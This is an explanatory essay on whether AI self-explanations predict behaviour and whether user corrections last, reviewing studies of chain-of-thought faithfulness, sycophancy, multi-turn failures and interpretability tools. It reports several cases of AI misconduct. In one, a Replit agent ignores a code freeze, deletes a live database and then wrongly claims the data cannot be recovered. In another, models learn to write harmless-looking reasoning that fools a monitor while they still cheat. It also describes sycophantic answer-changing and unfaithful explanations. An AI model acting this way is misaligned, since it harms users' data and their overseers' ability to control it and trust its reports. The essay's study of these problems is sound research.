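*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so a single word could be too literal an answer. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect "background desiderata", which are standards that users take for granted and might not mention even when describing their goals. For instance, users probably don't want Claude to switch their program to another programming language.

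The constitution says that "Claude should ask for clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity." It also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user really wants. But Askell and colleagues consider excessive caution a real drawback too, so asking needless questions would not be a safe default. They leave Claude to judge which ambiguities are genuine. In most cases they prefer good judgment to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation.

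Like OpenAI, Anthropic admits that its models don't always behave as its document describes. Even a model that followed either document faithfully could fail the secretary. In the pad thai example, the email about the allergy gives the model a reason to ask. But the secretary's two sentences about the museum trip don't mention separated parents, so a model that hadn't thought of them could build the app without asking a question.

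## Does a system's account of its reasoning predict what it does?

If the system builds the trip app without considering separated parents, the secretary may notice only when one of them complains. She will then probably ask the system why it left them out. A user who wants to correct the system's reasons needs that answer to predict its behaviour well, while one who just describes the fault and asks for another version depends on it less.

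### What counts as a good answer to "why?"

When the mail assistant files a message about a child's inhaler under "Payments", the secretary might see its chain of thought or only a summary. She can also ask why it chose that folder, and the model then writes a self-explanation, after the decision has been made. A summary can leave out or distort parts of the chain of thought, so results about chains of thought may not hold for the summaries that many lay users see.

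An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names what drove the model's behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide this into four conditions. Each step has to matter, so a step fails if the model would give the same answer with that step replaced by its opposite. The answer has to depend only on the stated reasoning. The reasoning has to include every important cause, though not every calculation. It should also be sound, for instance logically correct, but they are less strict about this because a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

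Nobody can look up the true cause of a decision in a model's billions of weights, so researchers often test whether an explanation is useful. One such test, counterfactual simulatability, checks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do if the input changed. If the assistant writes that it chose "Payments" because the message mentioned the trip fee, the secretary should expect the same message without the fee to go elsewhere. If it still goes to "Payments", the explanation has misled her.

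### Planting a hint

Researchers can know what caused a model's answer by introducing the cause themselves. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question, but switches to B when researchers add a line saying that a professor favours B. If it does this consistently, the line caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead justified whatever answer they had picked. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put the answer directly into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned this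 about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models in December 2025, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models' reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials overall, with rates of 2% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These percentages include trials in which the model didn't follow the hint, where leaving it out may be harmless. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but they also reported hints in 68% of trials that contained none, and their accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. The figures for reporting are probably too high, because Mehta's software counted a mention whenever it found words such as "hint" or "notice", so a reply like "I see no hints" could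 have counted.

A newer study avoids the first of these problems. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) picked out cases where the hint had clearly changed the model's answer, then asked the model why it gave that answer. On exam questions, Qwen3.5-397B, a large model from Alibaba, named the hint in 38% of these cases. They also had the model judge stories from a web forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the user's stated opinion had changed the model's verdict, the model never gave that opinion as the reason.

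Hint tests cover only one known cause, usually a crude one, and they become less useful as models learn to ignore such hints. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that the tests can overstate how unfaithful a model is. A model that leaves a professor's opinion out of its explanation might still give a good account of why it turned down a loan.

### The case for self-explanations

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, looked at ordinary decisions instead. They gave 18 models short descriptions from seven data sets and asked for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. Each model also explained its answer. The researchers then took a second case from the same data that differed from the first in at most two features, such as the patient's age and cholesterol.

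Five other models had to predict the first model's answer to the second case. They did this once knowing only its answer to the first case, and once after also reading its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%, which means the explanation removed a third of their errors. A gain of 0 would mean the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain would mean it made their predictions worse.

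Explanations from all 18 models helped predict what the models would do, fixing between 11% and about 37% of the wrong predictions. Accuracy rose by only 4 to 11 percentage points, because the predictors were already right most of the time. On average, explanations fixed 43% of the wrong predictions for judgements about diabetes, but only 6% for moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit.

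Mayne and colleagues also checked whether a model explains itself better than another model could. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer:

| Family of the model that made the decision | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
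| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanation improved predictions of its behavior more than an outsider's did. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the outsider's explanation gave about nine-tenths of the improvement, so most of what these explanations provide seems to be a sensible account of why any capable model would give that answer. Such an account is useful for prediction because models mostly decide on sensible grounds, but it would help least when a model has done something odd.

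The explanations also left most of the errors in place. Some of these were unavoidable because a model can give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have produced a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from the explanations, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although its stated principle implied that it would let the car continue.

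### When people do the predicting

The predictors in that study were language models, and people may learn less from the same text. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question and guessed its answer to an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one.

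With explanations, people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more right answers in 700. When language models did the guessing, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The comparison is rough, because the models could decline to guess and the explanations came from three different models. Still, it suggests that tests that use models as guessers could greatly overstate how much explanations help people.

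Hong and Roth write that explanations measurably improve people's accuracy, which overstates a small difference. The rise in confidence is much clearer. Their volunteers did best when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. In other cases, a plausible detail drew people away from a correct guess. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer concluded that the model would classify police work as dangerous.

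### Twenty-six wrong answers in thirty

Karvonen and colleagues wanted explanations for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), searches for such behaviour and then runs experiments on it. One case began when a user asked Google's model Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained this function:

`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

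When `max` is 10 and `min` is 2, the computer picks a random whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma wrote that the result was between 2 and 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs.

CHIVE first collects 30 answers from a model to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real chatbot conversations. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It then forms theories about the cause and tests them by editing the prompt, collecting another 30 answers each time and counting how often the behaviour returns. Finally, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation. An investigation costs one or two dollars.

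For Gemma's mistake, the experiments included these:

| Edit | Share of answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename `max` and `min` to `a` and `b` | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Rename only `max`, to `a` | About 17% |
| Rename only `min`, to `offset` | About 7% |
| Rename them to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what each number does | 73% |
| Remove all the code around the function | 93% |

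The names "max" and "min" misled Gemma because together they suggest the top and bottom of a range. Its summary followed the names even after it had worked through the arithmetic correctly. The table also shows that the surrounding code didn't cause the error and that an explicit comment hardly helped.

Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits and treat the investigator's explanations as uncertain, because many are probably partly wrong. They turned the measured effects into claims such as "renaming the parameters would change how often this error occurs". They counted a claim as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it had moved it by 15 or less. The false claims were hard to dismiss at a glance because the investigator had thought each one worth testing.

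This provided a test for explanations of all kinds. A predictor model reads the original conversation and a claim, and estimates how likely the claim is to be true. A good explanation should make the predictor's estimates more accurate.

Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B why they had behaved as they did and gave these ordinary self-explanations to five predictors of varying ability. The explanations did not improve the predictions. Mayne and colleagues, whose findings seem to conflict with this result, tested routine judgements about rows of data, while Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE, which collects mistakes and surprises. A lay user is more likely to ask "why did you do that?" about a surprise, so the CHIVE result is probably the better guide to how useful the answer is.

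### Turning internal states into words

If a model's own account of its reasoning is unreliable, another program might be able to find the cause of its behavior inside the model. As a model turns input text into output text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have several tools for interpreting them. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of features, each with a label. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

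A third tool, the natural-language autoencoder, describes an activation in ordinary sentences. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of the model writes the description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. Training rewards both copies for bringing the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

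Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure success like this:

share recovered = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation / error of always guessing the average activation)

A score of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The researchers' systems scored 0.6 to 0.8. A description can score well without being true or even readable, since two copies of a model could in principle develop a code that only they understand. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text and penalised them for drifting too far from normal language.

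The researchers tested some descriptions by experiment. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line was about grabbing a carrot. The description of its activation mentioned a rabbit before the model began the second line, which ended with "rabbit". They then changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, changed related words, converted the text back into numbers and used these to alter the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house", so the description reflected something that influenced the poem.

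Natural-language autoencoders have also helped find a hidden motive that Anthropic trained into a model. Automated investigators identified the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with the autoencoders and in less than 3% without them. But the descriptions sometimes include things that are not in the conversation, such as the made-up quotation "Wearing my white jacket". Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and seek other evidence before they trust a description. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of words or word pieces for every activation it reads.

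Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the autoencoders, tested all three tools on CHIVE's claims about Gemma. They scored each predictor by how often it would rate a true claim as more likely than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
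| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools gave better results than reading the conversation alone, and two made Gemini's results clearly worse. Calling the tools more often didn't help, and neither did a night of automated attempts to improve the instructions for using them.

The natural-language descriptions usually mentioned both the feature in question and the behaviour, but only 3 of 479 true claims came with a description that said the feature caused the behaviour. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma filled in "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Before reading the descriptions, the predictor correctly predicted that changing the default would make a difference. The descriptions were full of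 famous streamers, so after reading them the predictor attributed the name to Gemma's own knowledge and wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools do better at finding trained-in motives because such a motive shows up as a topic that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as chocolate in every recipe. The cause of Gemma's mistake was already visible in the prompt, but the tools didn't connect the names to the error. Better tools might find such links, or finding them may require methods that trace the computation itself. The test also couldn't cover causes that no prompt edit can isolate, which are the ones researchers most want these tools to find.

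### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They showed Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B their own conversations and trained them to answer yes-or-no questions such as "If the parameters were renamed, would your description change?" The correct answers came from the experiments' measured results.

Both models improved on new cases, including simulated conversations from a source not used in training. They also improved on planted hints, which the training had not included. Before training, the smaller model almost always said that removing the hint would change its answer, whether or not this was true, while the larger one almost always said it would not. After training, the smaller model recognised 82% of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its verdict, and wrongly reported a change in 9% of the others. The larger model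 still usually denied an effect, and recognised only 11% of the cases in which its verdict had changed.

This doesn't show that the models had learned to introspect, because a different model trained on the same facts about Qwen3-8B predicted its behaviour just as well. The training may have taught general patterns in Qwen3-8B's behaviour, which another model can learn too. Other experiments, including the one by Mayne and colleagues, have found a small advantage for self-knowledge, so the question is still open.

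Open-ended explanations would be more useful to a lay user, who may not know which edit to ask about. Training models to write them gave mixed results. The larger model's accuracy at telling whether a hint had mattered rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On CHIVE's own cases, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The models had learned to write confident, specific reports of what would change their behaviour, but the details were often wrong.

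### The dispute over chain of thought

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought. In 217 of them, the method or the safety argument relied on the text reflecting the model's real reasoning. The same was true of 14 out of 35 papers on medical AI.

Part of their argument is that a network does many calculations in parallel, while a chain of thought lists steps in order. When researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found that it combined a rough, memorised sense of the sum's size with more exact calculation. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying digits, the method taught in school. Models can also reach an answer by several routes at once, so deleting a written step may not change the answer.

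CHIVE also found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use. A user gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 shows and asked it to pick two for a story. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and the reason given in its chain of thought was that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

Defenders of chain of thought reply that on hard problems a model needs to write down its intermediate steps, much as a person needs paper for long division, so the text is part of the computation. They add that reading this text has proved useful for catching misbehaviour. A monitor can spot a plan to cheat on a task if the plan appears in the text, even if the text omits other parts of the model's reasoning.

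Barez and colleagues accept much of this, and want researchers to judge faithfulness task by task. They add that a gain in performance doesn't prove that the content of the written steps caused it, since some models also improve when they write meaningless filler such as rows of dots. They also consider the objection that people rationalise their decisions too. They reply that others can check a person's account against other evidence, such as documents, and that researchers can inspect a model's activations in a way they can't inspect a person's thoughts.

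Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides wanting the text for different purposes. Monitoring works if warning signs appear in the text often enough. Someone who wants to correct the system, like the secretary or the people who edited Hippo's tree of reasons, needs to know what caused a particular decision.

### Explanations that aim to convince

Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that the purpose of an explanation should be "to inform human users, never to appease or convince them". They warned that if training rewards a system merely for convincing people of a conclusion it has already reached, it rewards deception whenever that conclusion is mistaken.

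This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the mail assistant's developer asks users to rate its explanations. When the assistant has filed a message correctly, a true explanation will usually get a good rating. When it has made a mistake, the true explanation might be "I went by the sender and ignored the inhaler", and a smoother but false one could easily score higher. Over many ratings, the assistant would learn to give false explanations for its mistakes, which is when the secretary most needs the truth.

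Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded models for reasoning that a monitor found acceptable. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, argues from incentives, without measurements, that ordinary training also favours reasons that sound good to human raters. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations made volunteers much more confident but hardly more accurate, which shows why such ratings are a poor guide.

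CHIVE's yes-or-no training avoids this problem because it rewards an answer only if it matches the experiment's result, so a persuasive wrong answer earns nothing. Open-ended explanations are harder to train this way. For those, the models learned from reports the investigator had written, and they picked up the reports' confident style more reliably than their accuracy.

### What the secretary can do with the answer

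When the assistant tells the secretary that it filed the inhaler message under "Payments" because of the trip fee, she should treat this explanation as a guess to test. She can copy the message, delete the sentence about the fee, and have the assistant sort it again in a new chat. If the copy still goes to "Payments", the fee was not the whole reason, and she can try changing the sender next. CHIVE uses this method, which requires no knowledge of programming.

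The smaller the effect, the more times she needs to repeat the test. Gemma made its mistake in 26 of 30 runs with the old names and 1 of 30 with the new ones. At those rates, a single run of each version would show the mistake with only the old names about 84% of the time (26/30 × 29/30). But if an edit reduced a mistake from 60% of runs to 40%, a single run of each would show the improvement only 36% of the time, and the reverse 16% of the time.

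Asking the assistant to confirm her own theory is less useful. Before training, one Qwen model nearly always agreed that a hint had changed its answer and the other nearly always denied it, so neither model's replies were very informative. An open question such as "What in this message made you choose that folder?" at least doesn't suggest an answer, and the reply may name something she hadn't thought to test.

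Some actions can't be repeated safely. If an agent has emailed a live link to every family, the user can't have it send the email again under a different prompt to find out why it did so. She could run that test on a copy with invented families, if the product lets her make one. Otherwise she has only the agent's explanation and any record of what it did, and the record deserves more weight.

The trip app is different because its behaviour depends on its code. If she asks why a father can see his daughter's notes, a model can look for the answer in the code instead of giving an account of itself. But Gemma's mistake was also about code, and it came from relying on the names in it. If a function called `getOwnChildNotes` actually fetches every child's notes, a model could make the same kind of error and tell her that each parent receives only their own child's.

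## Does a correction take effect and last?

Suppose the secretary finds that the app gives each family one login, so a barred father can read his daughter's notes. She types, "Separated parents need separate logins, and this father must not see anything." Whether her message solves the problem depends partly on whether she is correcting one result, setting a rule for all later work, or ordering an agent to stop. People who think plain language is enough expect it to work, since their case rests on mistakes being easy to fix by asking again.

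### A wrong guess stays in the conversation

After a correction, the context window still contains the first version of the app and everything the model wrote about it, and the model computes its next reply from all of that text. It includes hundreds of lines of code that assume one login per family, followed by the secretary's one-sentence correction. The model may start again with separate accounts, or it may patch the old design and keep part of the wrong assumption.

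Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how well models recover when information arrives late. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a second model played the user, revealing at most one piece per message. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving school maths problems. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that hasn't yet been told about the melting might answer three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12.

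Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction was spread over several messages than when the model received it all at once. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message scored 95% as well as with the original wording, so the drop came mainly from spreading the pieces over several messages. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

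Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times and compared good runs with bad ones:

aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. For the same instruction, the best and worst runs were about 50 points apart on a 100-point scale. The models could usually still do the task, but users could be much less sure that they would.

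The researchers found several likely causes. Models proposed full solutions too early and guessed the missing details. They then relied on their earlier answers, even wrong ones, and their solutions grew longer than necessary. They also gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between. Long replies made the problem worse, probably because they mixed the model's own assumptions with the user's requirements.

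The simulated user only added missing facts and never told the model it had made a mistake, so a blunt "that's wrong, start again" might work better. But this user also never changed its mind and always supplied everything the model needed, so Laban and Hayashi think real conversations go worse.

Newer models lose somewhat less accuracy when an instruction arrives in pieces. In a retest by Laban's team, reported in The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with five models in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about 14 points lower when the instruction arrived in pieces, Grok 4.5 about 16, and the much older GPT-4o about 19.

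They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the trouble. They replayed 2,973 finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The average score rose by only 2.7 points, but there were large effects in both directions. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51% of the failed conversations now succeeded and 15% of the successful ones now failed. The change helped a great deal when the model had to call outside software but did harm when it had to write code, presumably because the earlier drafts were useful.

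Replacing one earlier reply may be enough to improve a conversation that has gone badly. Li and colleagues replaced each earlier reply in turn in 237 such conversations, and in 64% of them at least one replacement improved the result. Some of those improvements were probably luck, because the researchers made about six attempts per conversation. When they repeated 60 of the strongest changes twice more, 17 did not have the same kind of effect every time. The harmful replies were not consistently near the end, so a user can't count on finding them in the latest exchange.

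### Repeating the request or starting again

A user can try to outweigh the old replies by restating everything. Laban and Hayashi tested this with two models on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| In pieces | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| In pieces, with each message repeating all earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| In pieces, with a full restatement at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

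The restatement at the end gave each model all the information but recovered only about half of the loss. The old answers were still in the context window. The Decoder reports that the researchers therefore recommend opening a new chat when a conversation goes wrong, ideally starting with a summary, written by the model, of all the requests so far. The secretary would need to read that summary closely, because if it lists "one login per family" among her requirements, she will carry the mistake into the new chat.

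Training may reduce the problem at its source. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models fail because they misread the user's intent, not because they lack the ability to do the task. *Found in Conversation* (2026) supports this. It trained models to wait until they had enough information and then answer as they would have answered the complete request, which closed most of the gap. The models included small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, so the result may not carry over to the systems most people use.

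### Thirty-one error messages in a row

Many lay users respond to a failure by sending the error message back, as Karpathy did when vibe coding. In *Building Software by Rolling the Dice*, Chou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied videos of people vibe coding, including seven recorded sessions with 254 prompts in about 16 hours. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) reports that one non-professional in that study pasted 31 error messages in a row as debugging prompts. Only two of the seven people were not professional programmers. One wrote 21 prompts in total, so the messages probably came from the other, who wrote 79 in almost five hours while building a web app. They would then make up about two-fifths of that person's prompts.

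Users can reasonably send an error message once, because it shows the model where the program stopped, which they often couldn't put into words. But it doesn't specify what the program should have done, and it can't reveal that the overall design is wrong. After several failed repairs, the context window is also full of code that didn't work. Chou and colleagues call repeatedly sending prompts with the same intent "rolling the dice", because the user hopes for a better result from much the same information.

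Debugging seems to take up much of beginners' work. In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025), 19 students used 61% of their prompts to debug code that the AI had written. Four of them eventually restarted, three mainly because the earlier exchange had become overwhelming or confusing. Professionals get stuck too. Huang and colleagues observed one developer who had asked for an animated web banner about 30 times without getting the intended result. Unlike a professional, a lay user can't give up on the model and edit the code by hand, and so can only ask again, start over or find help.

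These sessions took place in 2025, and current agents can often run a program, read the error and repair it before the user sees anything. Users should therefore less often have to paste in one error message after another. Running the program doesn't help with faults that produce no error message, such as a login that lets in the wrong parent.

### When the user is wrong

A model that accepts every correction is also a problem, since users make mistakes. The secretary might skip a name, count 46 sign-ups where the app shows 47, and tell the chatbot that its total is wrong. A good system would count again and tell her that 47 is correct. Researchers call a model's tendency to put agreeing with the user ahead of accuracy "sycophancy". *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an early experiment in which just asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven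 tasks.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran a much more careful test on 11 newer models. Each trial contained a question, the model's answer, one line of pushback from the user and a request to answer again. In a matching trial, they deleted the pushback and kept everything else. Comparing the two shows how much more often the models changed their answers when the user pushed back.

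They began with 240 short moral dilemmas. In some trials, the user stated the opposite verdict with fair confidence. In others, the user mildly questioned the answer without proposing another. The table gives the extra changes of verdict in percentage points:

| Model | User states the opposite verdict | User only questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
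| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A model that keeps its answer under one kind of pushback may change it under the other, so a single sycophancy score can mislead. Across ten of the models, the rankings for the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated. The effects were about 40 points larger on dilemmas where the model's own answers varied from run to run. Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers under either kind of pushback, however uncertain it was.

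Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, so changing a verdict might be reasonable. Huang and Zhang therefore also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, where a change is either a correction or a new mistake. When the user stated the opposite answer with fair confidence, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer 68 to 75 percentage points more often than without pushback, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. In one trial, it worked through 54 rounds of a calculation and reached the correct side. After the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and gave a new wrong number.

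Claude Sonnet 4.6 also changed many answers, but most of those had been wrong. It showed new working in 15% of its replies without pushback and in 70 to 91% under most of the polite objections. The great majority of the replies with new working ended on the right answer. A user who saw only that both models often changed their answers would not know that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was checking its work while the other model was giving in.

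For the secretary, this suggests asking the chatbot to list the names and count them again, without first giving her own total. New working is better evidence than an apology, but it doesn't prove that the new count is right. When Huang and Zhang put a full calculation with one planted error into Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer, the model defended the wrong result against mild challenges more often than when the earlier answer gave only the wrong number. Nine of the 11 models ran with little or no reasoning before the answer, so the same models may give in less often when they reason more first.

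### Rules that should outlast one message

A standing instruction has to work in every later reply, including those where nobody mentions it. The secretary might tell her mail assistant, "From now on, anything medical goes to the nurse first." If the assistant follows this rule 98% of the time and its lapses are independent, the chance that it handles 50 medical messages without a mistake is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If 20 such rules apply to a single message, the chance that it follows them all is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Real lapses tend to cluster in difficult cases, so these figures are only a rough guide, but when lapses are this rare, a rule can seem to work in a short trial and still fail within a week.

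Benchmarks show that models forget. Scale AI, a company that tests models and supplies training data, maintains MultiChallenge, which uses long conversations to test whether a model follows earlier instructions, remembers what the user has told it, revises a document over several rounds and stays consistent with its own replies. GPT-5 Thinking scored 63% and the open model DeepSeek V3.1 scored 46%. Later models have probably done better, and the overall score doesn't separate forgotten instructions from other failures.

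The position of an instruction also matters. The models in Laban and Hayashi's study gave too little weight to the middle of a conversation, which is where a rule ends up if the user adds it partway through the work and then continues. Separately, Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma has an interest in this result because it sells software for selecting what goes into a model's context window, but the result fits with the other evidence.

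Professionals deal with this in different ways. Of the 99 experienced developers Huang and colleagues surveyed, 18 used written rules that the product adds to each session. Twenty-nine kept long chats so that the agent would retain the background, while a few preferred short ones. Eight developers called agents unsuitable for long sessions or for staying consistent between tasks, and four called them suitable. One wrote that the agent often failed to follow the guidelines on big tasks. These are opinions from autumn 2025, not measurements, but they come from people who were mostly enthusiastic about agents.

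A rule is safer once it is part of an ordinary program. If the trip app's code checks requests for medical notes against a list of permitted parents, it will make the same check for the fiftieth parent as for the first. The remaining danger is later changes. When the secretary asks for a new page next month, the agent may rewrite the check or build a page that skips it, and she won't see this in the code. Huang and colleagues observed 13 professionals, nine of whom reviewed every change an agent made, partly to catch such damage.

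### Telling an agent to stop

Agents also do things nobody asked for. Eight of the 13 observed developers said agents might create extra files, rewrite whole sections or install software that the task didn't need. One was working on a file when the agent changed it without being told to. The developers reduced the risk by giving agents only a few steps at a time, typically about two per prompt. Two had plans with more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. One developer ended a long, detailed request with an instruction to do only the first step.

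The best-known case of a stop order failing happened in July 2025 on Replit, an app-building platform. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur and investor, was making an app there and had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change until further notice. Replit's AI agent deleted the app's live database anyway. Chou and colleagues mention the deletion as an example of why sceptics want people to supervise such agents.

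The agent then told Lemkin that rolling the database back to an earlier state wouldn't restore the data. He tried it, and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate the database used for building an app from the one that holds its live data.

The code freeze failed because it was only text in the context window. The agent still had access to the live database, so nothing prevented the deletion once the model produced the command. The agent's statement about recovery was also generated text, like the self-explanations that turned out to be poor guides to surprising behaviour. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still recover. Replit's change was more useful than a firmer instruction would have been, because it limits what an agent can damage while building.

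An order to stop is harder to carry out than other corrections because it has to arrive in time. A wrong folder name can wait for the next message, but an agent may delete a database or email several hundred families in a few seconds. A message the user types in the meantime has no effect until the product passes it to the model. If the secretary sees an agent sending the wrong link, she should use whatever button halts the agent's program and discuss the mistake later.

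### Rewriting a model's state in words

The corrections so far all add text that a model may or may not follow. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, instead tried using ordinary language to edit a model's internal state directly. The method relies on a natural-language autoencoder, which turns a model's activations into a description in words and then turns that description back into numbers.

The experiment concerned models that check their own work too often. While solving a maths problem, such a model may write "Wait, let me double-check that" many times without changing its answer. Vitenko took the activation just before such a check and had the autoencoder describe it. The last paragraph of the description predicted what the model would write next. He replaced this paragraph with a prediction that the model would simply continue, and converted both versions back into numbers. The difference between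 them represents the edit:

δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

Here R is the part of the autoencoder that turns text into an activation. Adding a small amount of δ to the model's state should make the model more likely to do what the edited description predicts.

Vitenko first tested single edits on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, at 200 places where it had gone on with the solution and 200 where it had stopped to check. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with an expression of doubt:

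| Change to the model's state | Where it had gone on | Where it had stopped to check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random change of the same size | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The edits pushed the model in the direction their words described, and random changes didn't have the same effect. But the edits were far from reliable. After an edit containing a prediction that the model would continue, the model still stopped to check about three times out of four.

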